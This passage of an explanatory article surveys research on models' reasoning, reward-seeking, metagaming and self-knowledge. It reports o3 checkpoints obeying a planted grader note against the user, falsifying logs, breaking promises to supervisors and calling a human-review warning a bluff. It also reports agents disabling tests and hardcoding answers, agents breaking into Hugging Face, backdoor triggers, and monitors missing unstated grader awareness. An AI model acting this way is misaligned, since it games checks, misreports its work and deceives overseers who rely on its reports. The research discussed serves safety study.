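| Task | Ignored: handwritten | Ignored: model's own | Changed plan: handwritten | Changed plan: model's own |
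|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail runs, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan nearly as often as the model's own, but they hardly affected how the runs ended. The model presumably returned to its earlier plan. Unlikely wording can't fully explain the weaker effect, because off-policy sentences remained less effective even when an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities chose them. A sentence that the model writes itself may fit the plan under discussion better than a stock line such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this."

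Experiments that insert errors into a model's reasoning, like those of Lanham and colleagues, may therefore understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning when deciding what to do. This may not hold for every task, because on mathematics problems the models ignored handwritten sentences less often than their own.

### Tracing a hint that the text never mentions

The hint experiments described earlier show that a model can follow a professor's opinion without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where in the reasoning such a hint takes effect. They gave multiple-choice questions to the 14-billion-weight model used in *Thought Anchors*. They asked each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked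 one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of that reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Because the prompt no longer contained the hint, any influence the hint still had must have come through the pasted text.

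The more text Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check. Because the bias is spread across many choices, a monitor looking for a single false statement might not find one.

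This doesn't rule out that the model settled on the hinted answer at the start and wrote an argument to reach it. In Lindsey and colleagues' trigonometry example, a model did this by choosing a cosine that would produce the hinted result. Such an argument would also lead the model towards the answer step by step if it were pasted into a prompt without the hint. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly reflect reasoning after the fact. They prefer to see it as genuine but biased reasoning, partly because hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time.

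Du and colleagues ran a related test but left the hint in the prompt. They asked a small Qwen3 model to judge 100 personal disputes in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, and added a hint suggesting otherwise. The model gave the verdict the hint suggested 95% of the time with the hint and 37% of the time without it. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict, compared with only 15% with it. Because the hint was in the prompt for every continuation, the verdict was usually near certain before the model wrote anything, and no sentence could make much difference. A sentence's importance therefore depends on what the prompt already contains, and the pasted reasoning in *Thought Branches* had a measurable influence because the hint was gone.

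### Which remarks decide about a résumé

The last experiment in *Thought Branches* concerns a bias that models almost never state. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought, restarted each one once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the rate of "yes" answers after the model wrote a sentence from that group.

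A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised that rate by as much as 7.5 percentage points. On one résumé, noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a no but had next to no effect, because the model's answer was already settled by then. Counting which sentences accompany rejections would have ranked that sentence first.

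These effects are relative to what the model would otherwise have written. The paper says that describing a candidate as overqualified encouraged rejection, and on one résumé "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points. But "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it slightly on four of the eight résumés. This may be because the model was often about to write something worse for the candidate at that stage.

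Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men also tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of particular sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups. The regression used no resampling, and its result was statistically significant for only five résumés, but it suggests that much of the bias came through remarks in the text about skills and seniority that look harmless individually.

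### Large effects without a reason

A sentence or word can change the outcome without being a reason for it. An earlier resampling study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), replaced individual tokens in GPT-3.5's answers with other likely ones and sampled 30 continuations of each. One question asked the model to identify an American actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the model began to write "Mia Sara", after which it was almost certain to give that name. In a word problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail, though nobody would call the bracket the model's reason. Similarly, when the dinner assistant's remark about tiredness makes pasta more likely, resampling alone doesn't prove that the remark's meaning is responsible, even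 though that is the obvious explanation.

### Choosing a measure and paying for it

Du and colleagues criticise KL-based importance because it has no direction. It can't tell a sentence that leads the model towards its final answer from one that leads it away, and it also grows when probability moves between two answers nobody is interested in. They use a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

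advantage = p(original answer | text including the step) − p(original answer | text before the step).

In the dinner example, this is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential only if they are confident that the change exceeds 0.1, so the remark about tiredness would not count, even though pasta was half as common in the runs that never mentioned tiredness. The advantage is small because the assistant would probably have mentioned tiredness anyway. Du and colleagues accept this and point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero if the model reliably produces it or an equivalent. By their standard, only 1.8% of the steps written by their smallest model, with its extended reasoning turned off, were consequential.

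Filtering by similarity can leave few continuations to compare. If the assistant mentions tiredness in 98 of 100 restarts, only two remain. Researchers also set the similarity threshold by convention, and the filter might discard "The user doesn't sound tired" as a repetition of the original remark because the sentences share most of their words. In the blackmail study, language models also classified the purpose of each sentence and judged whether a response amounted to blackmail, so their mistakes carry over into the results.

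The method takes a lot of computation, which limits how widely people can use it. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Each sentence needs only one batch of 100 continuations, because the runs that restart after sentence 12 serve both as the runs with sentence 12 and as the runs without sentence 13. Analysing every sentence of one average solution still takes 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

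Resampling also needs outcomes that vary, and those may become rarer. Du and colleagues estimated how often three Qwen3 models had a better than 50% chance of a correct answer both before the first step and throughout the response. This was true of 25% of responses from the smallest model and 39% from the largest. In a later talk on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) warned that it may soon be impossible to interpret models this way.

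### Why resampling does not identify a reward

However many continuations a researcher generates, they only tell her more about the policy, which many reward functions could fit.

Even if she knew for certain that the remark about tiredness doubled the chance of pasta, she wouldn't know why. The developers may have rewarded suggestions that tired users liked. They may have rewarded short ingredient lists, and the remark may have become a habitual lead-in to a simple dish. Or the assistant may have learned from ordinary text, before any RL, that tired people eat pasta. If she also had the model from before RL, she could resample both versions from the same starting text. If the remark had the same effect in each, RL probably didn't create the connection. If it had an effect only in the later version, she would know that RL had changed how the assistant responds to the remark, but she would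 still need the training records to find out what the developers had rewarded.

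## When a model reasons about how it is graded

Reasoning that mentions the reward seems to be the clearest evidence a transcript could offer about what a model is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an example from a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a copy of the model saved late in an RL run meant to improve capabilities. The checkpoint had received no safety training. A user asked it for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

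The note almost certainly affected the answer, since a model asked for an odd number would hardly ever say 4 otherwise. It's less clear why the note had this effect. The model may have been trying to get the reward, or it may have taken the metadata for an instruction that outranked the user's, or assumed that whoever wrote the prompt had put the real task in the note. The researchers say they picked the transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how often the checkpoint behaves like this.

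*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports repeated runs of a similar task with a hint that rewarded odd answers. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. During training, the model also became more likely to follow the hint when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when the label was something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". So the model was responding to what the label meant, not just copying whichever number the hint mentioned.

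Confusion about the user's wishes doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. Some versions of the prompt said that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted, and the late checkpoint still sometimes followed it. Another version warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the user's instructions. The warning didn't stop the behaviour completely, and in some of these runs the model wrote that it was probably a bluff. The experiment is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that ignores the warning may not care about getting caught or may not believe the warning.

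### Reasoning about the test instead of the task

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post from OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya study this kind of reasoning in more varied situations. They borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means that a player uses knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. In a language model, it means reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the situation the prompt describes. This reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the scoring or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or talking to a customer.

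Researchers followed o3 through part of its capabilities training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

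In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model did not become much better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it afterwards, which suggests that it had become more inclined to raise the subject. Incentives also affected how much it reasoned about the evaluation. In one question-and-answer test, the prompt said that scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and this reasoning increased over training. The increase did not appear when the researchers changed the prompt so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

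A search for obvious keywords would have missed some of this reasoning. Later in training, the model increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the task. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, for various ideas about deception and testing. The researchers had to do extensive manual reading to find these uses.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reason for the model's misaligned actions can't be read directly from its reasoning. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will help decide what powers it gets, then must give a copy to a safety board that will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. During training, the model considered more and more possibilities about what the test rewarded, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. In one run it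 wrote about maximising its final reward and wanting to pass. A comment on *A Toy Environment* describes the checkpoint's reasoning as convoluted, and says that in some runs the model argued that nobody would catch it, while in others it argued that the developers intended the behaviour. Quoting only the line about reward would leave out the other motives that the model wrote down.

### When the talk of grading disappears

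Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released o3, which had been through safety training, with the late checkpoint on several tests. In one of them, Log Falsification, the model records values that exceed a required limit and can avoid penalties by faking the values.

| Test | Metagaming: late checkpoint | Metagaming: released o3 | Misaligned actions: late checkpoint | Misaligned actions: released o3 |
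|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Question-and-answer test with a reason to score low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On a third test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The Log Falsification result looks like a success, and the model may have learned to report honestly for the reasons its developers hoped for. But it may still consider what the test rewards and have learned not to write this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which happened. Both explanations predict honest reports and little talk of grading, so the fall to 2.7% doesn't favor either one.

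A model that values honest reporting for its own sake should keep reporting honestly even if it believes that the grader rewards faked logs, while one that quietly follows the grader should start faking them. Testing this requires a way to change what a model believes about its grader.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment. Getting a high reward doesn't by itself make a model reward-seeking, since the CoinRun agent got one without any concept of a grader.

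The researchers could have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one of their transcripts, a model called the stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. They instead trained the beliefs into the model with synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat some claim as true. Their contrastive version works as follows:

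1. Pick two interchangeable ways of doing something. In the programming language Python, for example, a program can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
2. Pick an authority to set against the grader, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership.
3. Have a language model write about 9,200 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. Half of them say that the grader rewards comprehensions, and half say that the other authority prefers loops.
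4. Train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents.
5. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
6. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the authorities prefer. If the documents had shown AI models writing comprehensions to please a grader, the copies could have imitated those models.

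Write f for the feature the researchers count, here comprehensions, and R for how often a copy's code contains it. Then

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, authority prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, authority prefers f).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the copies had followed the users instead, the gap would be negative. If both used comprehensions 55% of the time, it would be zero, even if their reasoning discussed graders at length.

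Percentage points become misleading near 0% and 100%, where there is little room for change, so the researchers also convert each rate p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. On this scale, the change from 40% to 70% is 1.25. A four-point change from 95% to 99% is larger, at 1.65, because it multiplies the odds of a comprehension by more than five.

The researchers added the opposing authority because an earlier version without one failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that aims only to satisfy its users could similarly infer that users want whatever graders reward. In the contrastive version, the documents state that users want the opposite.

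### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They tested three coding choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors itself or stops. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. The EU laws served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow them. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions for each coding choice took 36 trained copies of each checkpoint.

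On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other authorities. The gaps among those three stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had just become more obedient to any authority in the documents, these gaps should have grown too. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown.

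In another experiment, the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while the leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to write code with a tool that it could unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
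|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before this extra training, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the larger change came from the documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. The copies trained on those documents nearly always kept the promise, though the documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone reading their transcripts would see a model keeping its word and could not tell how much this depended on a belief about the grader.

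For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect this happened because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent. Comparing the two copies with each other is therefore more informative than comparing one copy with the original.

The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on Log Falsification. That makes the second explanation for the released model's silence more plausible, because the habit of following the grader was there before safety training. The experiment doesn't establish that the habit survived, since the researchers tested only checkpoints without safety training. Repeating it on the released o3 would test this directly.

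### Checking the measurement on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tried their measurement on models whose aims they had chosen, to check that it didn't always point to the grader. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which was the weakest of the three, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the measurement still pointed to the wrong authority for a model whose intended aim was known.

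A second check used models that the researchers hadn't trained. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with RL on coding tasks until both learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. The table gives, in percentage points, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Original | After learning to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
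| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, and the training had nothing to do with comprehensions. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change its coding style when its beliefs about the grader changed. Redwood's staff also had the impression that gpt-oss had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi. This check covered only two models, but it is better evidence than the first check because the behaviour came from RL and nobody had written the model's motives for it.

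### What the method assumes

The two trained copies are new models, so the conclusion about the original holds only if the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, number and tone, but didn't broadly compare the copies with the original on unrelated prompts. Some authorities' documents may also be more believable than others. That could distort the size of a gap, though it is less likely to explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

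The model also has to recall the belief while it works. Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, so part of the growth might reflect better recall. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only runs that recalled the claims correctly. But on each of the ten tests they added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, so the comparison rests on few early runs. A gap near zero is harder still to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. On an unfamiliar model, such a gap could mean that the model doesn't follow graders or that the training didn't instill the beliefs.

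All the evidence about growth during training comes from a single RL run. Future models may also detect beliefs planted in them, just as current models detect suspicious claims in a prompt.

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show why a model seeks reward. A model would produce a gap whether it values reward for its own sake or seeks it to avoid retraining and pursue something else later. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment*, one commenter argues that the number task helps distinguish these motives, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would be foolish to reveal itself by taking such an obvious reward. The reply is that the blatant answer doesn't rule out a hidden aim, because the checkpoint had never been trained to appear well behaved and a model could correctly expect that such minor misbehaviour wouldn't lead to serious retraining.

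### Pursuit or habit

In 2026, AI researchers and users argued online over whether models flexibly pursue reward or have picked up a collection of habits that happened to earn it. These two kinds of model would respond differently to new information. Suppose graders liked it when the dinner assistant called its suggestions "a real crowd-pleaser", and it now uses the phrase every night. A user tells it that the phrase irritates her and that she marks down every reply containing it. If the assistant is pursuing approval, it should drop the phrase. If the phrase is a habit, the assistant may apologise, explain why the phrase doesn't work on her, and still use it again the next day.

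Those who favour the habit explanation say current models behave this way. Claude Fable 5 reportedly keeps its verbal tics after agreeing that a particular user dislikes them. They also note that a programmer who uses GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every day reports never having seen it cheat, even though, according to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. They argue that a model that looked for a grader to satisfy in every conversation would waste so much effort that hardly anyone would pay for it.

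The other side replies that nobody claims models cheat all the time, and that other programmers do catch them cheating, especially on long unsupervised jobs. One programmer left an agent to work until every test passed, and found that it had disabled some tests and written the expected answers to others into the program. The other side's main evidence is the contrastive experiment, in which two copies of the late checkpoint differed only in what they had read about the grader and the leadership. One copy broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other, which a fixed habit of promise-breaking wouldn't explain.

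The essayist whose argument for habits prompted much of this exchange accepts the experimental result. He or she proposes that models pursue the score when a task looks like a graded exercise but mostly act from habit in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as specific to particular kinds of situations. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about how wide a range of situations leads models to seek reward.

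OpenAI found little metagaming in samples of real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from recent internal traffic for Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns sampled from ChatGPT. But these figures count only reasoning that the models wrote down and a monitor flagged. They also depend on where reviewers draw the line between the task and what lies outside it, a line that critics consider arbitrary. One of the post's examples comes from a test in which the model has to say whether a piece of text is part of how developers oversee it. It's hard to see how a model could answer that without thinking about oversight.

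Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving a model the same programming job in two forms, one with a numerical score after every attempt and one with the scoring criteria written as a description of what the user wants. If a task that looks graded makes the model pursue a high score, the model should exploit flaws in the criteria mainly in the first form. The proponent of this idea has informally seen something similar, with worse results whenever a score was present. Others suspect that the length of unsupervised work matters more, so the experiment should also vary how long the model works alone. In a second test, researchers could plant opposite beliefs about the grader in versions of the model, then give them everyday requests. If the model acts from habit, its behavior should differ little or not at all between the two beliefs, provided it recalls them.

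The two categories may also overlap. Training across thousands of tasks could have reinforced a habit of working out what a grader rewards and providing it. A model with that habit would adapt to new graders much as a model with a goal would, at least until it met a situation without a grader.

### Awareness of the grader that the text omits

Højmark and colleagues designed tests to bring out reward-seeking. In these tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without reasoning explicitly about the grader. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that models seldom mention the hints they exploit for reward.

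Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor reading the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Interpreting that figure requires knowing the monitor's false positive rate.

According to the system card for Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented training tasks differently depending on how easily it could exploit their graders, and the difference grew during training. Most of the model's unstated awareness of being graded looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work, though in some cases the evidence suggested that the model was acting to satisfy the grader. Anthropic also suppressed the representation of the grader by adding a direction to the model's activations. The model's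 behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping to produce behaviour that the graders rewarded.

The behaviour that changed was mostly style and presentation, and the representation was less active in deployment than in training. Both sides of the dispute can cite this as evidence. A representation of the grader influenced what the model did, which pursuit requires, but it mainly drove the sort of tics that the other side calls habits. Anthropic also found that making training tasks look more like real use could change some of these behaviours considerably while reducing grader awareness only modestly, so the awareness can't be their only cause.

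### Inferring a motive from an incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in alone doesn't show whether the agents were trying to steal the answers, as many people assumed, or to find out how the evaluation scored them.

Suppose investigators read the reasoning of several hundred agents from an incident like this, and most of the agents wrote that they needed to understand the scorer. One odd transcript couldn't explain that, but the transcripts wouldn't be independent evidence if the agents could read one another's messages. An early message might have given this motive, and later agents might have repeated it because it was in their input. The number of agents who gave the motive would then show how far the idea had spread, but would be weak evidence of how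 many would have reached it on their own. Reasoning that agents wrote before they first read the shared messages would be better evidence.

An agent's actions are also more informative than its stated reasons when the two motives would lead to different actions. An agent looking for answers has no reason to study scoring code once it has them, while an agent trying to understand the scorer might leave a file of answers unopened. Any agents that didn't join the attack would also be a useful comparison. If they had the same weights and instructions, a learned goal alone couldn't explain why the others attacked.

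Even good evidence of this kind would show the agents' immediate goal more clearly than their reasons for pursuing it. An agent might study a scorer to get the highest possible score, to avoid failing on a technicality, or because the instructions left it unsure what counted as success. Researchers could test what the immediate goal was by recreating the evaluation in a sealed simulation and telling the agents exactly how the scorer works. The agents should then attack much less often if their goal had been to learn how it works, but about as often as before if they had wanted the answers.

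## What models can report about goals they were trained into

An easier way to find out what a model pursues is to ask it. But even a true answer may be poor evidence, depending on how the model came to give it. Suppose the dinner assistant does favour simple dishes, but says so only because people write that about such assistants. It would give the same answer if training had made it favour elaborate dishes.

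### Where a true answer could come from

The table lists four ways in which the assistant could come to say, correctly, that it favours simple dishes.

| Source | How it could produce the statement | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Text seen in training | A review of the assistant said so | Instil a randomly chosen preference that no text describes |
| The conversation | Its earlier suggestions are in the text it is processing | Ask in a new conversation |
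| Simulation | It works out internally what it would suggest, then describes that | Ask about answers too long to work out internally |
| Stored effect of training | The training that changed its suggestions also changed how it describes itself | Train it on examples of the behaviour alone and see whether its description changes |

Another check is to have a second model, given the same text and examples, describe the first. If its description is as accurate as the first model's description of itself, the first model's answers needn't rely on special access to its own internal state.

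It is hard to tell whether a model's report comes from simulating its own behavior or from a stored effect of training, because training that changes the assistant's suggestions would also change the suggestions it simulates. Researchers therefore usually forbid written reasoning and vary how much the model would have to simulate. Without written reasoning, the model has only the few passes through its layers that produce a short reply, which is too little computation to simulate a whole evening's conversation about cooking.

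### Describing a policy learned from examples

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) designed their experiments to exclude the first two sources. They had GPT-4o write 500 multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, such as whether to take $50 for certain or gamble on $100. The questions didn't use words like "risk". They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to always choose the riskier option and another to always choose the safer one. In a new conversation, they asked each copy to describe its risk tolerance in one word.

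The risk-seeking copy answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The risk-averse copy always answered "cautious". The original GPT-4o gave a mixture, led by "balanced" at 34% and "cautious" at 29%. Both copies trained on the same questions with opposite answers, so the subject matter can't explain the difference.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on dialogues from Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get the other to say a codeword without saying it first. Each dialogue stopped just before the other player said the codeword, so it never appeared in the training data. The models still scored above 0.9 out of 1 when asked to pick the codeword from a list of 100 or describe it. They scored lower on questions about the game's aim, but still above the baselines. In a later version of the work, Betley and colleagues report that a model trained to write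 insecure code describes its code as insecure.

One commenter on the later version suggested that a model could give these self-descriptions without examining itself. Training on risky choices might narrow the range of characters the model could be writing as, and bold characters describe themselves as bold. An author replied that the game Make Me Say must be extremely rare in ordinary text. The commenter answered that characters who want someone to say something are not unusual. If the commenter is right, models' self-descriptions should be least reliable for the traits that people describe least reliably in themselves, such as dishonesty.

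Some of the results fit this explanation. After the risk training, the model also described the user's friend Lucy as fairly risk-seeking, though less so than itself. When Betley and colleagues added training questions about six other people, with the answers the original GPT-4o would give, this effect almost disappeared, even for people who weren't in the data. The model needed these contrasting examples to learn that the policy was only its own.

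A very small change to a model can produce such a self-description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the simplest kind of adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, is enough. Adding a single direction to the activations could also reproduce the full effect. This suggests a stored effect, in which one change alters both the model's choices and its description of itself. But the description would also change if the model produced it by simulating its choices, because the added direction changes those choices.

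### Knowing that there is a trigger without being able to name it

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to aim for one codeword when an invented six-digit code in the user's message began with 392, and for another when it began with 718. They then asked each model whether its behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message.

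The backdoored models gave the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 0.95. Control models, whose training data differed only in that the code had nothing to do with the codeword, gave "yes" a probability of 0.75. One "yes" therefore multiplies an auditor's odds of a backdoor by only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3. A "no" would be more informative, because it multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.25, or one fifth.

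When the researchers asked which code would trigger a model to aim for "bark", the models had no meaningful success in answering. They attribute this to the reversal curse: a model that has learned to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. In training, the code had always come before the behaviour. In the later version, models did better than chance at picking the right trigger from several options, but an auditor would already have to know the trigger to include it among them. The models could name a trigger in free text only after the researchers had added training examples with the order reversed.

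### Decision weights chosen at random

A model can describe itself as bold or cautious on the basis of a vague overall impression. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom had to make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a weight wᵢ for each attribute at random from −100 to 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher value of

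Σ wᵢ · oᵢ, summed over the five attributes,

where oᵢ is the option's score on attribute i, adjusted to a common scale. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

A model may not learn exactly the weights its trainers intended, so Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights it was using from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

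| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense was little help in guessing the weights, because they were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

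This further training also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't set, so the models relied on their own assumptions about what each would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain much of the accuracy before this training, because the models' choices for these characters presumably followed common sense too.

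Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models look inward to answer. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports. The reports are about Macbeth, so a model may have learned his tastes as it would learn other facts about a character, then used them both to choose and to report. In that case, the report would still identify what drives the choices. If training had instead stored the choices and the reports separately, later training could change one without updating the other.

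### Predicting one's own answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' predictions about themselves keep up with changes in their behaviour. For example, they asked models what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The models had to reply without first writing the next item or any reasoning. Without special training, they did about as badly as if they had always guessed the most common reply. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task.

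Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% with more training examples. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model evidently used something about itself that wasn't in the training examples.

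Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a fixed description of itself stored during the earlier training, its predictions would have kept matching the old behaviour. They suggest that the model simulates itself, working out its answer internally and then finding the answer's second letter.

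The failures fit this explanation. Models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be positive, perhaps because those texts are too long to simulate. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. A developer might want to ask a model about this kind of tendency. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for the tasks on which the models succeeded, one could just run the prompt instead of asking for a prediction.

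### Tendencies that nobody instilled on purpose

A goal shows up across many situations, so simulating one answer reveals little about it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know their broader tendencies. Their nine sets of tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules while using tools and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They measured how often each of 12 models showed the behaviour under different conditions, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

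| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
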